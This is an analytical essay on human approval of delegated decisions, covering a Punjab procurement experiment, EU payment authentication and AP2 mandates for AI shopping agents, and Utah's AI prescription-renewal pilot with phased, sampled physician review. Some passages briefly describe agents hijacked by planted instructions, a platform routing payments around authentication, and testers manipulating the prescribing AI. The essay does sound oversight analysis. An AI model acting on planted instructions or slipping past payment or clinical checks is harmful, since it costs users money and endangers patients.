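None of this shows the effect of an approval requirement, because nobody assigned the requirement at random. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, ran a randomized experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 procurement officers, who buy routine supplies for public offices. Before the government paid for a purchase, a separate monitoring office had to check the paperwork and approve it, a procedure known as pre-audit.

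The researchers randomly divided the officers' workplaces into four groups. Officers in one group received more autonomy. They could make small purchases from a cash fund without prior approval, and monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list for other purchases. Officers in a second group could earn bonuses for good performance. A third group received both changes, and the fourth continued as before. The researchers compared the prices that officers paid for the same kinds of goods, using detailed descriptions to account for differences in quality.

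Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average, but they worked better where the monitor didn't delay approvals.

These differences help explain why autonomy worked. Relaxing pre-audit saved the most where the monitor was slowest, whereas it should have raised prices if pre-audit had mainly been stopping officers from wasting money. This suggests that the approval process itself added to costs. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment has reason to charge more, for example, and an officer who can't predict when an approval will arrive has less freedom to take a good offer. The bonuses fit this explanation too, since an officer can't do much to earn one if someone else controls when a purchase goes through.

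However, the researchers did not assign monitors at random, and slow monitors may have worked in districts that differed in other ways. We can therefore be more confident that autonomy reduced prices overall than that monitors' delays explain why it reduced them more in some districts. The experiment also loosened pre-audit without abolishing it. Officers still needed approval for purchases outside the cash fund, and they still answered for their spending.

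In their VoxDev summary, *Autonomy – not rules – may be a government's best weapon in the fight against corruption*, the researchers conclude that in many places pre-audit is "probably doing more harm than good". They recommend greater autonomy together with rigorous audits after purchases. The experiment gives good support for greater autonomy in Punjab, but less for rigorous audits afterwards, because it didn't separately vary how thorough those audits were.

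### Purchasing officers and AI agents

An approver can cost the principal money as well as save it, so a company deciding whether to keep a sign-off on an AI agent's work should examine the reviewer's behaviour as well as the agent's. A senior engineer who approves nearly everything after two days certainly delays the work and may offer little protection. Removing her sign-off would be much harder to justify if she answered within an hour and regularly stopped serious mistakes. The result for bonuses similarly suggests that a company may gain little from a more capable agent while its work waits for approval.

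But AI agents don't share the officers' motives. Governments require pre-audit partly because an officer might take a bribe or favour a friend's business, and the monitor can have selfish motives too. A coding agent has no use for a bribe, so one reason for prior approval doesn't apply. It can still misunderstand its task or follow instructions planted by an attacker, and a company may need a reviewer to catch those failures. Officers may also have tried harder once they had more control over their work, whereas a company that relaxes approval for an agent should expect only to save time. Officers also had careers to protect, so an agent might do worse than they did when approval is removed.

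Agents also differ from procurement officers in speed. An officer who starts buying badly can make only so many purchases before someone notices, but an agent can repeat a mistake across hundreds of files or accounts within minutes, so a month-end check could come far too late. The agent's speed also makes any wait for approval a larger share of the total time. A day's wait may hardly matter to an officer who needs a week to arrange a purchase, but it can account for nearly all the time taken by a change that an agent writes in ten minutes.

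The possible losses also differ. Routine supplies have a limited price, so an officer's worst mistake with the cash fund is fairly small. Suppose an office makes 1,000 purchases of $100 each. A 9% saving is worth $9,000, and 90 purchases would have to be completely wasted to cancel it. If an agent with similar freedom could delete a database worth $900,000, one deletion per hundred such offices would cancel all their savings. The average price in Punjab is a good guide to relaxing approval for many small, repairable actions, but it is little help in judging actions like the deletion of Amazon's environment.

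A company could adapt the Punjab design to learn about its own agents. Amazon, for instance, could have added the extra approvals to its 335 critical systems in random order and compared the systems that already had them with those that didn't yet. It would probably have learned much more about delays than about outages, because every change has a waiting time but severe outages are rare. To find out whether reviewers catch dangerous changes, it would also have needed to insert some harmless test cases, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts.

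## Payment rules: approving each purchase or approving a mandate

Amazon could choose which changes needed a senior engineer's approval, but in the European Union, lawmakers have largely decided which online payments need the payer's approval. Suppose a user tells an agent to "buy two concert tickets for under €200 in total, from any seller, by Friday". The agent can search, compare seats and fill a basket without asking, but before it pays, the user's bank or card issuer must normally check that she agrees to this particular payment. Lawmakers designed this check to stop thieves from spending other people's money, but for a shopping agent it works as a prior-approval rule.

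### An exact amount to a named seller

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment. The payer has to prove her identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only she knows, such as a password; something only she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed rules, most of which have applied since September 2019. Authentication produces a code that the payment provider may accept only once.

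For online payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code is valid only for that amount and that payee. If the user approves a €184 basket and the price rises to €188 before the payment goes through, she has to approve it again. She also has to approve again if the price falls, or if the agent finds the same seats for €150 from another seller.

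Dynamic linking therefore takes the final decision on the payee and the amount away from the agent. The agent still chooses which sellers to search and which basket to present. Article 5 also doesn't require the prompt to show what the money will buy, so a user who approves "€184 to a ticket agency" could be buying a ticket for the wrong night. The agent keeps much of the real authority over the purchase, even though the user has formal authority.

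Approving €200 in advance doesn't solve this, mainly because the errand allows any seller. The payer can authenticate a maximum when the final amount is unknown, but the general rule ties each code to a payee she has agreed to. A hotel can block €200 on a guest's card, for example, because the guest knows which hotel it is. She can also approve several payments as a batch, but that approval has to specify the payees too.

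Giving the agent her password and access to her phone would defeat the purpose of the check, because the evidence would no longer be something only she knows or has.

### Testing the errand against the exemptions

Payment providers may skip strong authentication in some situations, which could let an agent with a way to pay complete a purchase on its own. Four of these exemptions could matter to a consumer's shopping agent.

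| Exemption | Main conditions | Does the errand qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value payment | At most €30. Earlier online payments since the last authentication must total no more than €100, or number no more than five | Only if the tickets are very cheap |
| Trusted payee | The payee is on a list that the user created through her provider | Only if the agent buys from a listed seller |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee as an earlier payment that the user authenticated | No, because it is a single purchase |
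| Low-risk transaction | At most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate, with no warning signs | Possibly |

The low-value exemption applies to each payment separately. Two €30 tickets bought together cost €60 and don't qualify, but an agent could buy them one at a time without involving the user. The running limits would soon stop an agent that split its purchases this way.

The trusted-payee exemption has no maximum amount. The user authenticates when she adds a seller to her list, and later payments to that seller can go through without further authentication. This doesn't fit the errand, which limits the price but doesn't specify a seller. An agent could spend €2,000 with a listed seller unless the provider or some other control stopped it.

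The low-risk exemption suits the errand best. The European Commission set these maximum fraud rates, measured by value:

| Payment of up to | Card payments | Bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A €184 purchase falls in the middle row. For a card payment, the user's provider can use the exemption only if fraud accounts for no more than €6 in every €10,000 of such payments. The provider must also check the payment in real time for warning signs such as abnormal spending, unusual device or software information, and a payee in a high-risk location. An agent could easily produce such signs, for example by connecting from a data centre at an hour when the user is normally asleep.

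Even when a payment qualifies for an exemption, the provider may require authentication. The exemptions give discretion to the provider, which can choose whether to pass it on to the agent. Companies may have another option, because regulators can exempt dedicated business payment systems that are at least as secure.

The low-risk exemption replaces approval of each payment with an audit of overall results. The provider calculates its fraud rate over a rolling 90 days and must immediately tell the regulator if the rate exceeds the limit. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, the provider must stop using the exemption for the payments concerned, and it can resume only after the rate has been back within the limit for one quarter. Independent auditors examine the method and the reported rates at least once a year. Someone deploying agents could similarly let them act alone for as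 long as a measured rate of harm stays low. But the fraud rate counts only fraudulent or unauthorised payments, so it would not rise even if many agents bought overpriced tickets.

### When the merchant initiates the payment

The authentication rules apply to payments that the payer initiates. When a merchant initiates the payments, such as a streaming service charging a stored card, the user authenticates the arrangement at the start and doesn't have to approve each later charge. According to the law firm Ashurst, strong authentication is needed both when an AI agent initiates a payment for someone and when it sets up such an arrangement with a merchant.

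The user could therefore authorise one ticket agency to charge her up to €200 when suitable seats go on sale, but she would still have to choose the agency first. A shopping platform might try to get around this by acting as the merchant, charging her itself and then paying whichever seller the agent had picked. This probably would not count as a merchant's payment if her own agent triggered the charge. If it did, almost any purchase by an agent could avoid authentication in the same way.

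### Signing in person and signing in advance

In 2025 Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for proving that a user authorised an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The original version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. A later specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be closed, meaning it covers one particular basket, or open, meaning it sets limits for a future one.

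If the user is present, she signs closed mandates:

1. The seller signs a description of the basket, such as two seats in row M for €184.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a consent screen that no language model may operate.
3. The user reviews the basket and signs. A hash, which is a short code computed from the basket's contents, ties her signature to that basket.
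4. The seller checks the checkout mandate, and the company supplying her payment details checks the payment mandate.

This is still approval of a single act, but it covers more than dynamic linking does because the user also signs for the goods. She could notice that the tickets were for the wrong night.

If the user expects to be absent, she signs open mandates in advance. For the errand, these would specify two tickets, a total under €200 and a Friday deadline. They also contain the agent's public key, which others use to verify its signature, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a basket, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with her open ones. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks the basket against each limit and rejects it if any check fails.

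The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces the risk of an agent acting on outdated consent. An agent also may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it doesn't buy two pairs of tickets with one permission. This rule depends on the agent obeying it, although AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful payment company would also keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used.

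### Approving a range

A user who signs a closed mandate approves one purchase, while a user who signs an open mandate approves every purchase within its limits and lets the agent choose among them. She should therefore judge an open mandate by the worst purchase it allows as well as the one she expects. The errand doesn't name the concert, and it allows a pair of €199 seats behind a pillar, two seats in different rows, or tickets from a reseller she has never heard of.

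Each added limit reduces the agent's discretion. But anyone who defines a new type of limit in AP2 must also supply a procedure for checking it. Such a procedure is easy to write for "adjacent seats" or "one of these five sellers", but much harder to write for "good seats" or "a fair price". The agent therefore keeps its discretion over whatever the user can't express as a testable rule, including much of what makes a purchase good or bad.

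An open mandate also doesn't appear to satisfy dynamic linking by itself, because it doesn't fix the final amount or, in this errand, the payee. An EU provider would still need an exemption or the user's approval of the chosen basket. Even the example given by Worldline, a payments company, is narrower than this errand, since it involves limited-edition sneakers for under €250 from one named shop.

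### What remains for a dispute

After a purchase, AP2 leaves a mandate and a receipt for the checkout and another pair for the payment. Someone investigating a complaint can recompute the hashes to confirm that the documents belong together. The documents show what limits the user signed, which basket the agent accepted and how much it paid. If the agent spent €230, they would show that it broke the limit.

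They wouldn't show which other tickets the agent found or why it rejected them. If the agent paid €199 for seats that another shop was selling for €140, the record would look just like that of a good purchase. The specification also doesn't define how long anyone must keep the documents, how to retrieve them or how to resolve the dispute. Companies checking a mandate can accept a signature backed by an agent provider on a trusted list instead of the user's own credential. The evidence of her consent is then only as reliable as that provider.

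### What EU and UK regulators have done

As of early December 2026, the 2015 directive and the 2018 regulation still govern EU payments. Their successor, the Payment Services Regulation, is close to adoption. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's final vote is expected to begin on 14 December, according to a Greek news report (Dnews, *Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*), so probably not before autumn 2028.

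The new regulation addresses some related problems. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that consumers will have a right to reimbursement when a fraudster impersonates their payment provider and manipulates them into paying. This wouldn't help a user whose agent chose badly. Under the recitals of the April compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies that supply technical services would be liable for failing to support strong authentication, but only for direct financial damage up to the amount of the payment. It is unclear whether a company that runs a shopping agent would count as such a supplier, particularly if it also initiates payments, which the recitals exclude from technical services.

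EU regulators have not treated agents as an urgent reason for new payment rules. Regulation Tomorrow reports that in November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) saw no immediate need for new guidelines as a result of the EU AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks the main question in Europe is how to implement agent payments, rather than whether the law permits them, and that specific guidance may follow.

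The UK still has its own version of dynamic linking, but it has gone further in questioning its rules. In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned that agents create new risks for retail customers, while NatWest, Lloyds and Starling prepared for trials (Reuters, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). In March 2026, the FCA said it would consider whether regulation needed to change to support agent payments (Payment Expert, 2026).

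HM Treasury, the finance ministry, then consulted on payment law from July to October. It asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments should change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. It also proposed requiring banks to let authorised payment firms lodge a mandate for a series of payments. The Treasury presents this as giving consumers more control over varying recurring payments, but an agent could plausibly use the same arrangement. These are proposals, and UK providers still have to apply strong authentication. The government plans to begin removing requirements relating to it, according to a joint response by the FCA and Payment Systems Regulator.

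### Who pays when the agent buys badly

The best evidence for approving each purchase comes from research on payment fraud. A joint report by the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank, covering 2022 to 2024, concluded that strong authentication had helped reduce fraud, although criminals were adapting. An attacker who hijacked an agent to send money to a fake ticket shop would often need the user to approve the payment. If the user had instead approved a mandate covering any seller, the attacker could stay within its limits without alerting the user.

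This evidence doesn't show that people notice poor purchases. The user sees a price and a seller, but usually not the €140 alternative that the agent missed. Claude Code's prompts have a similar weakness, since they show a command without its consequences. But a purchase is easier to understand than a shell command, and most people approve far fewer purchases than commands, so approval probably works better here than for coding agents.

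The main advantage of a mandate is that the agent can act while the user is busy or asleep, which matters when tickets sell out in minutes. The checks on price and quantity also work as well on the hundredth purchase as on the first, whereas a person may have stopped reading approval requests by then. But the user has to think carefully before setting a mandate, and the participants in Yan's experiment who could set standing rules mostly chose to be asked each time.

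A mandate can also leave the user with losses she would have expected someone else to cover. European payment law generally requires providers to refund unauthorised payments, so her right to a refund depends largely on whether she authorised what the agent did.

| What the agent does | Within the limits? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pays €199 for seats available elsewhere at €140 | Yes | The user, unless the agent's vendor agreed to compensate her |
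| Pays €230 | No | Disputed, but the user can argue that she never authorised it |
| Pays €180 to a seller who never sends the tickets | Yes | The seller, if the user or her provider can recover the money |
| Buys tickets for the wrong night | Only if the mandate gave no date | Unclear |

The first case is the hardest for the user. She signed a limit of €200, the payment stayed within it, and the seller delivered what it had promised, so she has little basis for a claim against her payment provider or the seller. That leaves the vendor that supplied the agent. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that the consumer, the payment provider or the merchant has usually been responsible, and that agents complicate this division. Ashurst adds that it is unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions, and advises companies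 to settle this in their contracts.

There is a good case for making vendors bear some of these losses, because they choose the model and can measure how often it buys badly, whereas an individual user can't practically find out before she delegates. A vendor's promise to compensate her would be a bonding cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense. But a vendor that covered every disappointing purchase would encourage users to write loose mandates and complain later. A narrower promise, such as refunding the difference when the agent ignored a cheaper offer for the same seats, would be easier to administer. To settle such claims, the vendor would have to log the offers the agent rejected, which AP2's mandates and receipts don't record.

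The user can also avoid much of the risk by writing a more specific mandate. For example, she could ask for two adjacent seats at a named concert, for under €200 including fees, from any of three sellers she trusts. The agent could still look for the best price and buy while she slept, provided her payment provider applied an exemption, but it could not buy from an unknown reseller. She could still overpay, but by less than €200, a risk many people would accept to avoid watching a ticket queue. The same arrangement would be much less attractive for a €20,000 car, because she could lose far more and approving the final purchase would take only a few minutes.

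## Utah's prescription renewals: from approval of every decision to sampled audit

Utah is testing an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, that renews prescriptions. At first, a physician has to approve each renewal. If the system proves safe, physicians will check its decisions afterwards, and later they will check only a sample. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the arrangement on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* and described it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. It is similar to the arrangement for European payment providers, which may skip authentication for some purchases as long as their fraud rate stays low.

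### What the AI may renew

Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a prescription renewal. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, provided the company follows an agreed safety protocol. Patients who are harmed can still sue. Despite its title, the agreement was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025.

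The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug and it appears on a list of 192 drugs. These include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may never renew a controlled substance, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

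A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the name and drug, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled.
3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
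4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The AI must refer a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if the information conflicts, if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician if they have concerns.

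Doctronic must log every decision point and report to the Office each month. The reports must include how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, how often the physician agreed, any complaints, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also report harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient is hospitalized because of a renewed drug, the hospital may never tell the company.

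The absence of reported harm is only weakly reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, recorded two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

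### Earning autonomy in phases

Schedule B of the contract, the safety protocol, reduces human review as more patients use the system.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

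The biggest loss of control comes between phases one and two, even though physicians still review every case. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient receives anything, but in phase two she can only tell the patient to stop taking the drug. The contract doesn't set a deadline for the phase-two review, so a patient could be weeks into a 90-day supply before a physician reviews the case. State officials have since said the review happens soon after the AI issues the prescription. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but this contradicts both the contract and the state's description.

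News reports also disagree about how the first 250 cases are counted. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico article, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The contract counts the first 250 patients overall, and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reads it the same way. In FOX 13's *Utah launches state-approved AI program to handle prescription refills*, the head of the Commerce Department also refers to the first 250 transactions, without mentioning drug classes. The overall count is correct unless the Office has amended the protocol in writing. The contract lists nine classes of drugs, so counting by class could have required physicians to approve 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

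Reaching 250 patients is apparently not enough to move to phase two. Schedule B lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state later said that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", which leaves the decision largely to the Office's judgment. Relying on judgment was defensible before anyone knew how often physicians would disagree with the AI or with each other, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether more autonomy is justified.

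Utah has since written a stricter rule for another company, Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that to advance, the app must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions that rule out the drug or require a physician immediately. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians approve prescriptions in advance for Nolla's first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% each month. Doctronic's conditions for advancing are therefore vaguer than Nolla's, although many of its drugs are more dangerous.

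### How 91% agreement became 97%

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

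A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal could go ahead without it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests, probably far more than the pilot had.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
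| – The first physician agreed | 655 |
| – The first physician wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| – Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| The AI referred the case to a physician | 280 |
| – The physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| – The physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it didn't cover the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved. If a second physician had reviewed those too, and the two physicians were equally strict and judged independently, we would expect one case in which only the second wanted more information for every case in which only the first did. The second physician would then have questioned about 43 of the 655, leaving 612, or 85% of the AI's recommendations, that both approved. The same AI could therefore fall below Nolla's 95% requirement or exceed it,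 depending on how the state counts agreement.

The disagreements may not all be the AI's mistakes. The same calculation implies that two physicians would agree with each other in about 88% of these cases, close to how often they agreed with the AI. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the Office similarly reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements in its early reports as posing no risk or, at worst, a minor-to-moderate one.

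Doctronic's own physicians carried out these reviews, and the company needs favourable results to reach phase two. Each "overly cautious" verdict also supports changing the AI to approve more renewals. The physicians may have judged honestly, but the results need independent confirmation. The Office started an independent evaluation after the May results, and its slides list third-party validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot.

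The percentages were also published without a clear number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and the pilot was still in the phase planned for 250 patients, so a few hundred requests is a reasonable guess. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be roughly 86% to 94%.

### What the physicians could not see

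The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed something because it wasn't in the pharmacy records and the patient didn't mention it, the reviewing physician would probably miss it too. The physician would then agree with the AI, and the case would count in the AI's favour.

Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) lists other information that a full health record may contain, such as worsening kidney function, a new pregnancy, or a bad reaction after a single dose. The record may also show that a hospital stopped a drug that the pharmacy database still lists as an active prescription.

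The Office nevertheless recommended against making access to full records compulsory. It argued that many ordinary renewals involve no more information than Doctronic would have without full records, because busy clinics approve renewals in batches and Utah pharmacists can issue emergency refills from their own records. It also cited an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude the people who would benefit most. It recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason when a patient declines both.

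This is a reasonable compromise for some drugs, but one of the Office's arguments is weak. The Office says full records would add little protection because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic obtain current laboratory results before renewing two blood thinners and a related drug, clopidogrel, and that it obtain a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. All four drugs were on the list. The Office also concedes that full records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

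### What a clean record proves

Now suppose that physicians review the first 250 cases and find no serious errors. The AI could still have a dangerous error rate and have been lucky. If it makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which the probability of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%. At any higher error rate, a clean record would be even less likely. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3, so the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

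| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true error rate could be much lower than the upper bound, or even zero. But a short clean record can't rule out a rate that would be unacceptable at scale. An AI that makes a serious error in one case out of 500 would have a 61% chance of getting through 250 cases without one, but only about an 8% chance of getting through 1,250. Phase two would therefore add a lot of evidence if it went ahead as planned.

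Whether 0.24% would be good enough depends on the alternative. Physicians also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. But the pilot can't prevent most of these deaths, because people miss doses for many reasons besides an expired prescription. To compare the AI fairly with ordinary care, the state would need to measure serious errors in both.

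The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper bound after 250 cases with no serious errors found doubles to about 2.4%. Physicians may miss errors because they lack the patient's full record or because of approval fatigue, as with permission prompts for coding agents.

The cases also need to be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 250 patients each renew two drugs, the pilot will have 500 decisions but less evidence than 500 separate patients would provide. For example, if the AI fails to learn about one patient's kidney disease, it could make the same mistake with both of her drugs.

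#### Pooling different drugs

A single error rate for all 192 drugs can hide a much higher rate for a few of them. Only five drugs on the list are in the class for preventing blood clots, where a mistake can cause severe bleeding. If patients requested every drug equally often, only about seven of the first 250 renewals would come from this class. Even if all seven were correct, the 95% upper bound on the class's error rate would be about 35%, using the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers. The state would learn very little about whether the AI asks the right questions about bleeding from hundreds of correct renewals for allergy tablets and vitamins.

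The mix of drugs could also change. If the first patients mainly want contraceptives and later ones are mainly older people with heart disease, the overall error rate could rise without any change in the AI. The count by drug class that Politico reported would have addressed much of this problem, because 250 error-free cases in every class would give an upper bound of 1.2% on each class's error rate. But reaching 250 cases in every class would have taken much longer, particularly for rarely requested drugs.

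The Office responded in its May memorandum by proposing different rules for some drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and any similar drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinners and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The AI could never renew a short course of steroids on its own. The Office based these limits on what clinical experts know about the drugs, which was sensible because the pilot had produced hardly any evidence about each one.

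#### Changing the AI

A clean record is also evidence only about the version of the AI that produced it. Under Schedule B, Doctronic is expected to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly and to use clinical outcomes in training. If the company made a major update after 1,000 clean cases, only the next 250 would directly test the new version. If those were clean too, the upper bound for the new version would be 1.2%, rather than the 0.24% calculated from all 1,250 cases.

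Updates that make the AI less cautious would matter more than others. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs after physicians found some referrals too cautious. This would spare some patients an unnecessary wait for a physician. But the AI would then approve borderline cases that it used to refer, so its earlier approvals would be little evidence of how well it handles them. The Office has said that it isn't rushing to reduce this caution.

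TechTarget also cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Her concern applies directly to a system that was granted autonomy because of its past results. The state could return Doctronic to an earlier phase after a major update, at least for the drugs affected. An easier first step would be to run the new version on stored cases and have physicians review those in which its decision changed. This would catch some errors, but it couldn't show how patients would have answered any questions added in the update.

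### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this reassessment, patients might stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

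The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It mainly argued that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Several medical professionals had also reviewed the plan before launch, and the state adopted many of their suggested changes. The Office received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Officials noted that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, and complained that the Board should have made such a recommendation in a public meeting.

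The state had a fairly good case against immediate suspension. Stopping the pilot in phase one would have kept the state from gathering evidence, and would have prevented few bad renewals if the physicians were reviewing them carefully. But nobody independent had yet checked the quality of their review, and the argument doesn't support moving to phase two, when the AI would act before any physician review.

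The Board's complaint about being left out was stronger. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promised to share its benchmarking results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. If consulted, the Board could have raised its concerns about particular drugs before launch, when changing the list would have been easier. Officials replied that the Board has only an advisory role, but they could have consulted it without giving it a veto.

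Other organisations objected mainly to what would happen after phase one. The American College of Physicians told the Board it was concerned about any proposal to let an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewals depend too much on individual judgment to count as low-risk paperwork. If that is true of every drug on the list, more clean cases would not justify phase three. But the argument is more convincing for blood thinners than for vitamins, and the pilot could help show which renewals need a physician's judgment.

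The Office also tried to make Doctronic more accountable for mistakes. The company had obtained malpractice insurance for the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. These terms matter more as human review decreases, because physicians would check fewer renewals before patients take the drug.

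The Board has since gained some influence. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told Fierce Healthcare that the two bodies had formed a joint working group, and in his slides he asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots. Nolla met the Board before the state approved its app, and a physician the Board chose will oversee the reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will also help oversee the expanded programme, which now includes two large health systems.

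### After twelve months

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the January announcement. Its AI could prepare a renewal but couldn't issue one without a physician's approval, so it had much less autonomy than the state's term "autonomous AI" implied. The Office also had no robust evidence of benefits by the spring, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

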